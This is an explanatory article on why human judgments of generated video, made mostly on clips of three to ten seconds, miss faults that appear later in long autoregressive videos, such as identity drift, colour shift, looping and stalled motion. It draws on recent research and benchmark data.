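# Clip duration and long-horizon drift in human evaluation of generated video

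## How generated videos are made longer and how people are asked to judge them

Text-to-video models turn a written description, called a prompt, into a video. No simple measurement can settle whether the video is good, so developers ask people to judge it. Judges, also called annotators or raters, watch videos from different models and either pick the better one or score each one. Developers combine many of these judgments to work out which model is better.

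Clip duration is the length of the video shown to a judge, usually between two and ten seconds for generated video. Models can now generate much longer videos. In *Goodbye Drift*, Bendel, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report stable output of more than 40 minutes, though only when the camera stands still and an existing signal, such as a depth map, guides every frame. Some faults appear only as a video goes on, because of the way models make video.

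### How a model makes one short piece

The dominant design, according to *WaveAlign* (2026), is the video diffusion transformer. In training, a diffusion model receives real clips with random noise mixed in and learns to estimate the clean clip. To generate a new clip, it starts from pure noise and removes some at each step, guided by the prompt. *Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of the scene as forming in the early steps and the fine texture in the late ones.

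The transformer, the network that removes the noise, belongs to the same family as the networks behind chatbots and, like them, works on tokens. A separate network, called a variational autoencoder, first compresses a clip into a smaller block of numbers (*Ride the Wave*, 2026). The transformer treats that block as a long sequence of tokens, each of which stands for a small patch of the picture over a brief moment. *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) puts one compressed frame of 480p video at about 1,560 tokens. Once the noise is gone, the autoencoder turns the block back into ordinary frames.

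To update each token, the transformer computes how much weight to give every other token in the whole clip. This computation is called attention. The model works on all the frames together instead of finishing one before starting the next, as MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains in plain language. A face in the last frame can match the face in the first because the model worked out both at the same time.

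Attention also makes longer clips slower to generate. A clip of N tokens has N² pairs of tokens, so doubling its length quadruples the computation that attention requires. In *Every Query Routes Itself*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Wan2.1, an open model that Alibaba's Wan Team presented in *Wan* (2025). They count 75,600 tokens in a five-second clip of 81 frames at 720p, or about 5.7 billion pairs, which the model processes in each layer at each denoising step. Generating the clip takes 28 minutes on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and attention accounts for most of that time.

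The share of time spent on attention also rises. *AdaCluster* (2026) measured 67.1% for an 81-frame video of about 70,000 tokens, and 83.8% when a higher resolution brought the same video to 180,000. Extra frames add tokens just as extra pixels do. In *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) generated cartoons about a minute long, each with over 300,000 tokens. With full attention, generating one such cartoon would have taken 11 times as long as generating twenty separate three-second clips totaling a minute.

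Developers train video models on short clips. The training window, the longest stretch of video a model has learned to produce in one piece, is often about five seconds. *Helios* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual output of mainstream models at five to ten seconds.

### Going past the training window

The standard way to get a longer video is autoregressive extension: the model generates each new piece from the pieces it has already generated. It makes the first piece from the prompt alone. It then takes that piece as given and denoises a second piece that continues it, then a third that continues the second, for as long as the user wants. If $x_i$ is the i-th piece, the probability of the whole video breaks up as

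$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=p(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Read literally, the formula makes every piece depend on everything before it. Few systems can do this, because the history would soon hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. In practice, each new piece depends on a reduced version of the past, typically the most recent frames. Bendel and colleagues point out that the formula then holds exactly only if the reduced version contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next, which it rarely does. Many systems also keep an anchor frame (papers call it an attention sink or frame sink), an early frame that stays permanently in the model's memory to hold appearance steady. Wang and colleagues used this setup for their own method and its closest rivals when they generated 30-second videos, six times the training window. The first piece stayed in memory throughout,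 and each new piece otherwise drew only on a window of 21 compressed frames.

Small errors can grow under this procedure. Suppose the third piece comes out slightly too orange. The fourth piece continues the tint and adds a small error of its own, and both carry over into the fifth. The model cannot use later parts of the video to correct the colour, because it has not generated them yet. Training often makes the problem worse, because a model that learned to continue real footage must, once in use, continue its own slightly faulty output. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias. The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues note that colour shifts and blurring persist in models that were exposed to their own output during training. Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the numbers that mark each frame's place in time, since a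 long video contains numbers that did not appear in training. Zhang and Agrawala called the underlying cause an open research problem in 2025.

### The faults that come late

Drift is a generated video's lasting departure from its own earlier appearance, which grows over time. A half-second flicker is not drift, nor is a sunset that the prompt asked for. Usage varies widely. Zhang and Agrawala use "drifting" only for falling picture quality and call the loss of earlier content "forgetting", while *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) makes much the same distinction between "error accumulation" and "attribute drift". The broad definition covers all of these, but it matters to viewers which part of the picture has changed.

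Identity drift is a change in the features that make a person, animal or object recognisable as the same one. For example, a woman is icing a cake, and forty seconds later her nose is narrower, her earrings have disappeared, and she no longer looks like quite the same woman. *LongLive-RAG* (2026) observes that once the recent frames contain such errors, later pieces of the video can build only on the altered face.

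Scene degradation is drift in the colour, exposure, sharpness, texture or layout of the picture as a whole. For example, in a video of an empty beach at noon, the sea may gradually shift towards neon blue and the sand may lose its texture.

Looping means that motion or content repeats, or that the video returns to an earlier state without cause. For example, a man fills a cup with coffee, the cup is suddenly empty, and he fills it again. Repetition is not always a fault, because some motion, such as running on a treadmill, is naturally repetitive.

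Stalled motion is movement that fades until the video is nearly a still picture. For example, a dog trotting through a park might slow and freeze in mid-stride while the video keeps playing. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) measures this in videos made with Self-Forcing, a well-known method of autoregressive extension. The dynamic degree, an automatic measure of whether a video contains substantial motion, was 44.58 for 30-second videos and 29.61 for 240-second videos.

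The same system can show several of these faults. *ABot-World-0* (2026) lists falling quality, changing identity and stagnating motion as problems that occur beyond the training window. But a video can loop or stall without drifting. A frozen video's late frames look almost identical to its early ones, so it would pass a check that only compares the two.

Onset time is the moment in a video when a fault first becomes visible to a viewer. If a fault's onset time is twenty seconds and the clip duration is five seconds, even a careful judge will not see the fault.

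### Ways of asking people

In a forced choice, the judge picks the best of two or more videos, usually made from the same prompt. On a rating scale, the judge gives each video a score, for example from 1 to 5. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation and found that 44 used only automatic scores. Of the papers that asked people, nearly 70% used a forced choice, and 17 used rating scales of three or five points.

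Researchers tend to prefer comparisons to ratings because judges rate by their own standards, so one judge's 4 may be another's 3. Zhang and colleagues describe rating scales as the noisier method, with more disagreement between judges. Choosing between two videos is easier, but it takes many more sittings. Ten models make 45 possible pairs for every prompt, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Showing each judge several videos at once reduces the number of sittings, but the judge has to keep more videos in mind, and picking only the best one leaves the order of the rest unknown. Keeping several videos in mind is harder when they are long. Dalal and colleagues used pairs for their one-minute cartoons because they considered both rating long videos and ranking many of them at once too hard for judges.

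A comparison between two videos can produce a winner even when both are bad. *AVGen-Bench* (2026) had judges compare speech quality in pairs, with a "Tie" button for cases where neither video was better. For written text inside videos, it used a three-point scale instead, because two videos full of gibberish lettering would also have tied, and the results would not have shown that both had failed. The same reasoning applies to faults that appear late in a video. If two models both fail to preserve the heroine's face, a comparison shows at most which one preserved it better.

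Researchers can ask judges for one overall verdict or ask separate questions about separate qualities. Zhang and colleagues do both. They ask which video the judge prefers, and they also ask about particular qualities, for instance "Which video has better consistency and less flickering over time?" Another question is whether the motion is natural, with a reminder to consider whether there is enough of it. Dalal and colleagues gave each judge one pair and one quality at a time, with the quality drawn at random from four: fidelity to the prompt, naturalness of motion, aesthetics and consistency over time. *MSBench* (2026), a test of videos with several shots, collected ratings on individual qualities and, in a separate study, overall preferences between pairs. Both studies hid the models' names and shuffled the order of the videos to keep reputation and position from swaying the answers.

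Pairwise choices still have to become a ranking. The usual tool is the Elo score, which comes from chess: a number computed from many pairwise choices, such that the gap between two models predicts how often judges prefer one to the other. If A and B are the scores of two models, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(B-A)/400}}.$$

In the study by Dalal and colleagues, the best method averaged 1033 across the four qualities and the runner-up averaged 999. The 34-point gap gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−34/400)), or about 0.55, so the best method should win about 55 of every 100 comparisons between the two. The researchers call this lead practically meaningful, and perhaps it is, but the runner-up should still win about 45.

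The runner-up on the average score, a method that attends to only about a second and a half of video at a time, came last of the four finalists on consistency over time. A single question about overall preference might not have revealed this. Elo scores also don't show clip duration, so a score of 1033 could come from judges who watched five seconds of video or sixty.

Asking people is slow and costs money, so developers often use automatic scores instead. VBench is a widely used set of these scores. In the version that Wang and colleagues ran, software grades videos made from 946 prompts on 16 qualities, including dynamic degree, and combines the grades into a total. VBench-Long applies the same approach to longer videos. How well either one agrees with viewers about faults that appear late in a video is a separate question.

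Developers train a reward model on human judgements so that it can score new videos without a human. They use its scores to rank or train video generators, so the clips the original judges watched can influence what later generators learn to produce.

So most of people's judgements are based on the first few seconds of what could be a much longer video. What can we infer about the rest of the video from these judgements?

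## How long the judged clips are, and why they are short

Some of the shortest clips are in the collections of human judgements that researchers use to check automatic scores. *SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) lists the longest video in each collection. VBench has human judgements on 21,110 videos, none longer than 3.3 seconds. UVE-Bench, a smaller collection for testing whether language models can replace human judges, has none longer than 6.1 seconds. VBench-Long assumes videos of about a minute, but it includes only prompts and software, with no human judgements of video quality. So when a paper reports that VBench agrees with viewers, that agreement was measured on clips of 3.3 seconds or less.

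Recent user studies often use clips of about five seconds. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Samples*, present Elastic Forcing, a training method for models that generate video piece by piece. They showed 42 participants two videos for each of 20 prompts, one from their own model and one from a rival, Krea Realtime, and asked them to score each one from 1 to 5. Every video lasted 5.1 seconds (81 frames at 16 frames a second). Their model averaged 3.354 and Krea Realtime 3.054. The paper lists game simulation and live-stream interaction among the uses of such models. Videos for either use could run for many minutes, but the 0.3-point lead was measured only on five-second clips.

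The public voting sites show slightly longer clips. On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, watches two videos from anonymous models and votes for one. The videos are "typically 5-8 seconds long", according to Arena's help page (2026), and voters must view both. The page gives no rule for pairs of unequal length. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets a standard length of ten seconds and counts only votes from evaluators the company has screened. If a model cannot reach ten seconds, evaluators see the longest video it can make. They can vote once each video has played for eight seconds, so they need not see the last two seconds of a ten-second video.

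Artificial Analysis tests for some of the faults that matter in long videos. Its prompts include people who leave the frame and come back, and characters who must look the same from one shot to the next, but all of this has to happen within ten seconds. Its separate video editing benchmark used to include nine prompts for extending a scene. Artificial Analysis has since retired them, reasonably, because extending a scene adds new footage and is not editing.

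Some evaluations used longer clips. In *MSBench*, 36 of the 218 videos that annotators rated on each dimension came from scripts for 15-second videos. *Prospective Forcing* (2026) compared 30-second videos. *Echo-Infinity* (2026) used videos of up to 240 seconds but required participants to watch only 60 seconds. *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory* (2026) used videos of 60 and 120 seconds but showed three five-second excerpts from each. All four papers study long or multi-shot video, where a five-second test would make little sense. The table also includes *VC-Bench*, a 2026 test of how well models join two clips, because the paper explains why it used five seconds.

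| Source of the judgements | Clip duration | What judges do |
|---|---|---|
| VBench, as listed by Matsuda and colleagues | at most 3.3 s | compare pairs |
| UVE-Bench, as listed by Matsuda and colleagues | at most 6.1 s | compare pairs |
| *VC-Bench* | 5 s | score from 1 to 10 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 5.1 s | score from 1 to 5 |
| Arena | typically 5–8 s | vote on a pair |
| Artificial Analysis | 10 s, or the model's maximum if shorter | vote on a pair |
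| *MSBench* | 15 s for some videos | rate separate qualities |
| *Prospective Forcing* | 30 s | choose from a pair, once per quality |
| *Echo-Infinity* | 30 s; 240 s, of which at least 60 s watched | pick the best of several |
| *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory* | 15 s of excerpts from 60 s or 120 s | choose from a pair, ties allowed |

### What products could make

For a time, judged clips were not much shorter than the longest videos public services could generate. In March 2025, Dalal and colleagues listed the maximum lengths as 20 seconds for OpenAI's Sora, 16 for Meta's MovieGen, 10 for Luma's Ray 2 and 8 for Google's Veo 2. A five-second clip was more than half as long as Veo 2's maximum and a quarter as long as Sora's.

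Matsuda and colleagues give much higher figures, 60 seconds for Sora and two minutes for Kling, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The figures probably differ because Dalal and colleagues looked at what a paying customer could request, and a developer may be able to make longer videos than it sells. A maximum length also doesn't show whether the model made the video in one piece or by extending a shorter one.

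Artificial Analysis has a rule for models that cannot generate ten-second videos, which implies that some commercial models still can't. Research systems can generate much longer videos. *Echo-Infinity* tested 240-second videos, and five seconds is about 2% of that length.

### The training window

The simplest reason for short clips is that many models make short videos. A training window is a number of frames, so its length in seconds depends on the frame rate. CogVideo-X 5B, the model that Dalal and colleagues started from, could generate three seconds at 16 frames a second or six seconds at 8, which is the same number of frames. Phenaki, an early model that can in principle generate video indefinitely, was trained on videos of only 1.4 seconds, according to Matsuda and colleagues.

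Training a model on longer videos takes a lot of computation and human work. Dalal and colleagues trained their model on cartoon segments of 3 seconds, then on videos of 9, 18, 30 and finally 63 seconds. This took the equivalent of 50 hours on 256 H100 chips, even though they reduced the computation by restricting attention to three-second segments and connecting them with a less demanding mechanism. They estimated that training on one-minute videos with full attention would have taken 12 times as long as training on the same amount of video in three-second pieces. They also needed people to write a paragraph of about 98 words for every three seconds of cartoon.

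A study that keeps its clips within the model's generation window does not have to extend them. To show judges 30 seconds from a five-second model, researchers must first choose a way to extend its output, and the judges then rate that method along with the model. If the colours go wrong at second twelve, it is unclear whether the model or the extension method caused the error.

This is a good reason to keep clips short when a model generates the whole clip at once. It is a weaker reason for the two models that Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared, which generate piece by piece and could have made longer clips. But both descend from Wan2.1, which usually outputs 81 frames, and the paper's main table of VBench scores includes both piece-by-piece and whole-clip models, which are easier to compare at a common length.

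### Fair comparison

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about why they kept to five-second clips. Their benchmark, *VC-Bench*, gives a model the start and end of a video and has it generate the part in between. They evaluated six open models and checked their automatic scores against scores from 30 volunteers. The real footage they had collected was mostly between 7.5 and 20 seconds long, but they reasoned that the open models produce a fixed five seconds and that longer output "would naturally degrade scores and is therefore predictable". They varied the resolution instead because they wanted to see the models at their best.

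Judging five-second clips is fair if the question is which model makes the best five-second video, since forcing a model to do something it was not built for reveals little about it. But the argument assumes that only the direction of the change in scores over longer clips matters. If one model scores 0.90 at five seconds and 0.80 at thirty, while another scores 0.88 and 0.86, both get worse, as predicted, but their ranking reverses. Finding out whether this happens with real models requires running the longer test. Yin and colleagues list the five-second limit as a weakness and recommend longer videos for future work.

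Their test sometimes required even less new video. The finished video had 120 frames, and in one setting the start and end clips supplied 96 of them, so the model had to generate only one second, with real footage on either side to guide it. That is a sensible test of whether a transition looks smooth, but it leaves hardly any time for drift to develop.

Models with different maximum lengths are harder to compare. A researcher can cut every video to the length of the shortest, but this removes the part where the longer ones might have gone wrong. Or the researcher can show each video at full length, as Artificial Analysis does up to its ten-second limit, so a five-second video may face a ten-second one. The longer video has twice as much time to develop a fault, but it also has more time to finish the action in the prompt, and voters may simply prefer longer videos. Researchers cannot tell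 from a vote which of these decided it. The site's ten-second limit keeps the mismatch small, but it also means voters never see anything past that point.

In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* still measured speed and price on a five-second video at 720p, while the current default settings are ten seconds at 1080p. As models improve, a site can raise its standard length without excluding too many of them.

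### Viewing time

Long clips also cost more to judge. If judges watch the two videos of a pair one after the other, $n$ votes on clips of $d$ seconds take

$$T = 2nd$$

seconds of viewing. For 1,600 votes on five-second clips, that is 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. With 63-second clips, the length that Dalal and colleagues reached in training, it is 201,600 seconds, or 56 hours. Neither figure includes time for reading prompts, replaying videos or making up one's mind.

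Researchers who cannot pay for 56 hours can collect fewer votes, but then the result is less certain. If judges prefer each model about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the preference rate is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

provided that the votes are independent of each other. With 1,600 votes, this is about 2.5 percentage points. Spend the same 4.4 hours on 63-second clips and there is time for only 127 votes, with a margin of about 8.7 points. A test with 1,600 votes would probably detect a lead as narrow as the one in the cartoon study by Dalal and colleagues, about 55 wins in 100, and a test with 127 votes probably would not.

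Voting on a public site would take far longer. On 12 May 2026, the text-to-video leaderboard at Arena was based on 420,893 votes for 39 models. Each vote compares two videos, so watching every pair once would take about 1,170 hours at five seconds a video and about 14,700 hours at 63 seconds. These voters are visitors who can leave whenever they are bored, so a site with one-minute videos would probably collect far fewer votes.

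Generating the videos also takes time and money. Arena warns that a pair may take up to ten minutes to appear, and it limits each user to two generations a day. Artificial Analysis uses 1,000 prompts for its main text-to-video benchmark. With one ten-second video per prompt, each model must produce about 2.8 hours of footage. One-minute videos would raise that to almost 17 hours, and because many services charge by length, the cost would also grow about sixfold.

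Longer clips are still feasible. *Prospective Forcing* gave each of its 59 participants only five comparisons. With 30-second videos, that is five minutes of viewing per person and about 4.9 hours in total, little more than the 1,600 short votes would take. But the sample was small, with 295 comparisons spread over three rival methods and two versions of the researchers' own. Large differences were still clear, but participants showed no significant preference between the simpler of the two versions and a method called LongLive on visual quality or consistency. The two may be equally good, or there may have been too few votes to detect a difference.

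Another way to save time is to generate a long video and have people watch only part of it. *Echo-Infinity* asked participants to watch 60 seconds out of 240, and says this was to keep the workload feasible. In the 120-second study in *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory*, each participant judged 30 pairs, not counting two check pairs of identical videos. Watching the 30 pairs in full would have taken two hours, while the excerpts took 15 minutes. A participant who sees an eighth of a video can still miss a fault, but excerpts from the middle and the end at least make it possible to notice late ones.

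Extra viewing time does not make up for a short clip. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark with 2,696 votes from seven annotators, locks the voting buttons for ten seconds so that people see each clip at least once in full. A five-second clip would play twice in that time, which might help an annotator catch a flicker but would not show what the model does after five seconds.

### The precedent of television

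Engineers were judging short video sequences long before video could be generated from a prompt. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for broadcasting and telecoms, publishes two widely used guides to picture-quality tests, ITU-R BT.500 and ITU-T P.910, both associated with test sequences of about ten seconds. It is hard to say how much this tradition influenced the people who now test generated video, because the training window alone would explain their choice of short clips. But the tradition is backed by experiments, and it makes a ten-second test look respectable.

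In *QoE in 10 Seconds*, Fröhlich and colleagues (2012) tested whether ten seconds is enough by having people rate clips of 10, 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds. They found no strong overall difference, though people rated the three longer durations slightly higher than the three shorter ones, mostly when the picture quality was high. Mercer Moss and colleagues (2016) tested clips shorter than ten seconds. Viewers were worse at judging compression from 1.5-second clips, but judged it about as well from five seconds as from ten.

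Any five seconds of a compressed video are a fair sample of the rest, as long as the scene and the settings stay roughly the same. Compression discards detail to make a file smaller, and if the setting is too harsh, faces look as blocky in the first second as in the fortieth. The encoder also works from the original footage throughout and regularly stores a fresh picture that does not depend on earlier ones, so errors have little chance to build up.

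A model that extends its own video has no original to return to, so the first five seconds are likely to be the best and a poor sample of what follows. Fröhlich and colleagues found that viewers rated longer clips slightly higher, whereas a video that drifts gives viewers more to dislike as it goes on. Their experiment supports using short clips to judge faults that are there from the start, but it did not test faults that first appear at twenty seconds.

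## What a five-second clip leaves out: identity drift, scene degradation and looping

A judge can see a fault only if the clip runs past the point where the fault begins. Sometimes the clip must also include an earlier part of the video, because a judge who never saw a character's red jacket cannot know that an orange one is wrong. The shortest clip that could reveal a fault therefore depends on the fault.

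Most published examples of late faults come from papers that propose a fix, and the researchers usually chose examples that make the problem obvious. These examples show that a fault can appear by a certain second, but not that it usually does.

### Identity drift

Within a single shot, identity drift can be slow and subtle. In *Reference Forcing*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated 60-second videos with LongLive and with four methods that build on it. In one video, an astronaut's dark visor turned transparent under LongLive and three of the four other methods. In another, a woman's face became lighter, and the strap on her left shoulder grew wider and brighter. A single frame may not look wrong, because some visors are transparent and the lighter face was still plausible.

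The researchers also measured how closely the subject in each frame resembled the subject in the first frame, this time over two minutes. Every method lost a similar amount of resemblance in the first five seconds, as the subject started to move. The methods differed more after that. Reference Forcing, the researchers' own method, lost about 30% less than LongLive, and the gap widened with time. Judges who saw only five-second clips would have compared the methods when they barely differed on this measure.

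These problems start at around five seconds partly because of the model's limited memory. *Recency Forcing* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on five-second clips has the whole clip in memory during training. To generate a longer video, it must drop old frames to make room for new ones, and it was never trained to work without them. The memory used in the paper holds 21 compressed frames, which is about five seconds of video. This particular problem cannot arise until the video outgrows the memory, so a five-second clip is too short to show it.

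Yu, Hayakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Disen-Forcing*, examined which parts of a model depend on the early frames. A transformer divides its attention among parallel units called heads, each of which weighs the frames differently. In Self-Forcing, most of the 360 heads give most of their weight to the frames that the model is currently generating, but a minority keep giving heavy weight to the first frame. When the researchers blocked access to the oldest frame in memory for the 72 heads that did this most, colours and identities changed visibly within five seconds. They saw no drift when they did the same to 72 other heads.

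Drift can occur within five seconds, but short clips seem to stay consistent partly because the first frame is still in the model's memory. Longer videos lose this advantage unless the model keeps an anchor frame.

A clip can reveal a slow change only if it includes the original appearance and a later one different enough that a person could notice, though people may still miss it. Zhao and colleagues used the last 20 seconds of a one-minute video to measure long-range consistency. A five-second excerpt from that stretch would show a judge the transparent visor but not the earlier dark one.

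A character's identity can also change abruptly when they return after an absence. For example, a woman in a green coat might walk out of a café and return with a different face after the camera has stayed on the other customers for fifteen seconds. A judge can notice the change only if the clip shows her both before and after the absence, so the clip must be longer than fifteen seconds.

The difficulty of the test depends on how much the model keeps in memory. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, LongLive generates video in chunks of three compressed frames, or about 0.75 seconds. For each new chunk, it uses the first chunk of the video and the last 1.5 seconds (the two most recent chunks). If the woman was not in the opening chunk, no frame in memory shows her after 1.5 seconds off screen. Some trace of her might survive in the numbers stored for later frames, but it may not be enough to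 restore her face.

For a model like this, the ten-second clips at Artificial Analysis are long enough for a real test of a returning character if she leaves early. A model that keeps ten seconds in memory could pass the same test because her earlier appearance is still in memory, and then fail after a longer absence.

An anchor frame helps only with characters who appear in it. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, since anything that first appears later in the video has no reference. If a character enters at second 10, leaves at second 15 and returns at second 30, a judge needs more than 30 seconds of video to compare her two appearances.

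### Scene degradation

Yuan and colleagues, who developed the long-video model Helios, sort drift into three types. Position shift is the loss of quality caused by the unfamiliar frame numbers in a long video. Colour shift is a change in colours that gets worse as the video gets longer. Restoration shift is the appearance of blur and noise, the kind of damage that image-restoration software tries to remove. They attribute restoration shift to exposure bias.

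Helios uses a different countermeasure for each problem. It numbers frames relative to the piece it is generating, so the numbers never leave the range used in training. It also keeps the first frame as an anchor. During training, the researchers deliberately damage some earlier frames by changing the exposure, adding noise, or shrinking the picture and enlarging it again, so that the model learns to continue from a damaged picture without making it worse.

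Yuan and colleagues' measurements over time are more useful for choosing a clip duration. They tracked saturation and the mean and variance of the red, green and blue values, along with an automatic score for visual appeal. These measures stayed fairly stable in normal videos. In drifting videos, they started out much the same, then shifted abruptly and remained unstable. The researchers add that drift rarely occurs at the beginning of a video.

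If this pattern is typical, a short clip is a poor basis for predicting how a longer video will hold up. A gradual colour shift might leave a measurable trend in the first five seconds, even if no viewer could see it. An abrupt shift leaves no such trend, so the first five seconds don't show whether the video will fail later.

Zhao and colleagues describe drift as gradual, as when a red jacket slowly turns orange. Drift may be gradual in some cases and sudden in others, since a jacket and a whole picture can change in different ways. Their resemblance curves can't distinguish the two because they average over many videos. If a hundred videos each break suddenly, but at different moments, the average still declines smoothly.

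Yu and colleagues measured how much quality generated videos lose over 30 seconds and over one minute. They compared an automatic picture-quality score, out of 100, for the first and last segments of each video. For Self-Forcing, which had a five-second training window, the average gap was 7.23 points in 30-second videos and 12.73 points in one-minute videos. For Causal-Forcing, a related model with the same training window, it was 9.38 and 12.96. By this measure, the loss at 30 seconds was more than half the loss at one minute for Self-Forcing, and almost three quarters for Causal-Forcing.

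Severe examples are easy to recognise. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a method called Deep Forcing turned the entire frame purple and blurry. In a 60-second example, Cao and colleagues let the model draw on only nine frames, a little over two seconds, and the motion became unstable and the scene changed. With 21 frames and their own method, the subject and the picture stayed stable for the full minute.

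Layout changes are harder to recognise because a moving camera also shifts everything on the screen. Minar, Oh and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Steady-Forcing* by studying generated nature scenes with a fixed camera. If a rock on the riverbank slides to the left in such a scene, the model has made a mistake. Their examples show parts of the scene that should be stationary gradually warping or moving. As with a changed face, a judge needs to have seen where the rock was before to notice the error.

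A judge can see blur and noise without such a comparison. They are visible in a five-second clip from the end of a long video, but not in the first five seconds if the picture is still clean then. For this kind of damage, the clip's position in the video matters more than its length.

### Looping

Yuan and colleagues observe that long videos sometimes return to their early frames, with the scene resetting abruptly or the same motion repeating. They attribute this to the frame numbers as well, because these can lead the model to treat a late frame as an early one.

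Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same failure in detail in *LoL* and named it sink-collapse, after the anchor frame, or "sink". They found it in LongLive and in Self-Forcing++, a version of Self-Forcing for longer videos. Both models use the opening frames as anchors, and their videos repeatedly return to those frames.

The explanation involves a little mathematics. These models mark time with rotary position embedding, which works like a set of clock hands turning at different speeds. Each new frame moves every hand forward by a fixed angle, and the attention between two frames depends on the angles between their hands. Any one hand eventually comes back to where it started. Cui and colleagues measure how well all the hands line up with

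$$C(\Delta)=\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_i\cos\omega_i\Delta\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_i\sin\omega_i\Delta\Big)^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance from the anchor frame, $K$ is the number of hands and $\omega_i$ is the speed of hand $i$. The value is 1 if all the hands line up and close to 0 if they point in all directions. The videos collapsed almost exactly where $C$ reached a local peak. At those moments, nearly all the heads in a layer gave heavy weight to the anchor frames at once, and the model copied them.

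Earlier work on models that generate a whole clip at once attributed repetition to a single frequency component of the position encoding. That explanation does not fit here. The closest component has a period of 118 compressed frames, but the videos collapsed at frame 132, and changing the frequency of any one component did not prevent the collapse.

Both models collapsed at compressed frames 132 and 201, whatever the prompt or the starting noise. At 16 frames a second, those points are about 33 and 50 seconds into the video. This is better evidence than a hand-picked example because it shows that the onset time depends on the models' design, not the scene. But both models are built on Wan2.1 and number their frames in the same way, so 33 seconds is not a general figure for when looping starts.

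If a video repeats every P seconds, a clip shorter than P contains no moment twice, so a judge needs a clip somewhat longer than P to recognise the repetition. For LongLive, this means showing more than 33 seconds from the start of the video. Even the 30-second videos in *Prospective Forcing*, which included LongLive as a rival method, would have ended about three seconds too early, assuming the same settings and frame rate. A short excerpt from around second 33 would show an abrupt cut, but not that the scene after it had appeared before.

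When Cui and colleagues changed the constant that sets the speeds of all the hands, the collapse came earlier or later but did not go away. Their remedy gives each head slightly different speeds, so that the heads no longer all line up with the anchor frames at once. With a moderate difference between the heads, the collapse was less severe but could still occur around compressed frame 750, just over three minutes into the video. A test on one-minute videos could have missed it. A larger difference removed the visible drops, and the researchers then generated videos of up to 12 hours. They describe collapse as rare in hour-long videos and do not claim to have eliminated it.

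*DySink* (2026) addresses the same failure with a method that retrieves earlier frames resembling the current scene, rather than always keeping the opening frames. The method also limits the influence of any retrieved frames that seem likely to cause a collapse.

A simpler remedy is to slow down all the clock hands so that they do not line up again before the video ends. Cui and colleagues tried this on 100-second videos from LongLive. It nearly eliminated the returns to the opening, but this was because the videos hardly moved. Their dynamic degree fell from 34.62 to 0.35.

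### Stalled motion

Minar and colleagues consider stalled motion only in the parts of a scene that should move. In one of their examples, a river's current gradually slows and has become a static texture by second 60. *LongTake* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a woman strolling down a busy Tokyo street. A video that starts well still falls short if she has almost stopped by the end of the shot.

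A five-second clip of a river can't show whether the water will keep flowing. The clip has to last until the movement has visibly weakened, which for the river happens sometime in the first minute. An excerpt from later in the video could also reveal the problem, since people know that rivers keep flowing. It would be less useful for a dog that has stopped walking, because real dogs also stop.

Methods that reduce drift can also reduce movement. Yu and colleagues compared Self-Forcing with and without an anchor frame. In five-second videos, the anchor frame cut the dynamic degree from 65 to 37 and improved subject consistency only slightly, from 93.81 to 96.17. The results were quite different in longer videos.

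| Self-Forcing | 5 s | 30 s | 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree, no anchor frame | 65.00 | 40.44 | 34.70 |
| Dynamic degree, with anchor frame | 37.00 | 35.66 | 35.83 |
| Loss of picture quality, no anchor frame | not reported | 7.23 | 12.73 |
| Loss of picture quality, with anchor frame | not reported | 3.40 | 3.10 |

After one minute, the two versions have about the same dynamic degree, but the version without the anchor frame has lost about four times as much picture quality. The five-second scores come from VBench and the others from VBench-Long, so the fall from 65.00 to 40.44 may be partly due to the change of software. Within each column, however, both versions were scored with the same software, and the comparison suggests that five-second clips show nearly all of an anchor frame's drawbacks and very little of its benefit. A developer who relied on such clips would have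 good reason to leave the anchor frame out.

Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of movement to how these models are trained. Self-Forcing trains a model to produce videos to which a larger or slower teacher model assigns high probability. Because the teacher's training data contain many static scenes, it also assigns high probability to nearly still videos. The anchor frame has no accumulated errors, so a model can meet this training objective by staying close to it.

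The effect can be even larger. An anchor frame reduced the dynamic degree of 30-second Causal-Forcing videos from 68.28 to 17.75. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how strongly their method uses the opening frames. With a weak setting, a church disappeared from one video and an octopus from another, while a strong setting almost froze the scenes.

The trade-off does not seem inevitable. Yu and colleagues gave only the 72 heads mentioned above access to the first frame, and trained the model to construct its motion without relying on that frame. The dynamic degree in one-minute videos was then 73.95. The loss of picture quality was 4.04, slightly more than with an ordinary anchor frame. Park and colleagues improved movement by first training a model on long real videos, because a five-second clip can't directly teach it about changes that take tens of seconds.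 The next stage of training still used five-second videos, but the resulting model had a much higher dynamic degree in 30-second videos than one that had started from short clips.

Minar and colleagues warn that dynamic degree can count a drifting background as movement, so a high score does not always mean that the right things are moving.

### What short clips do catch

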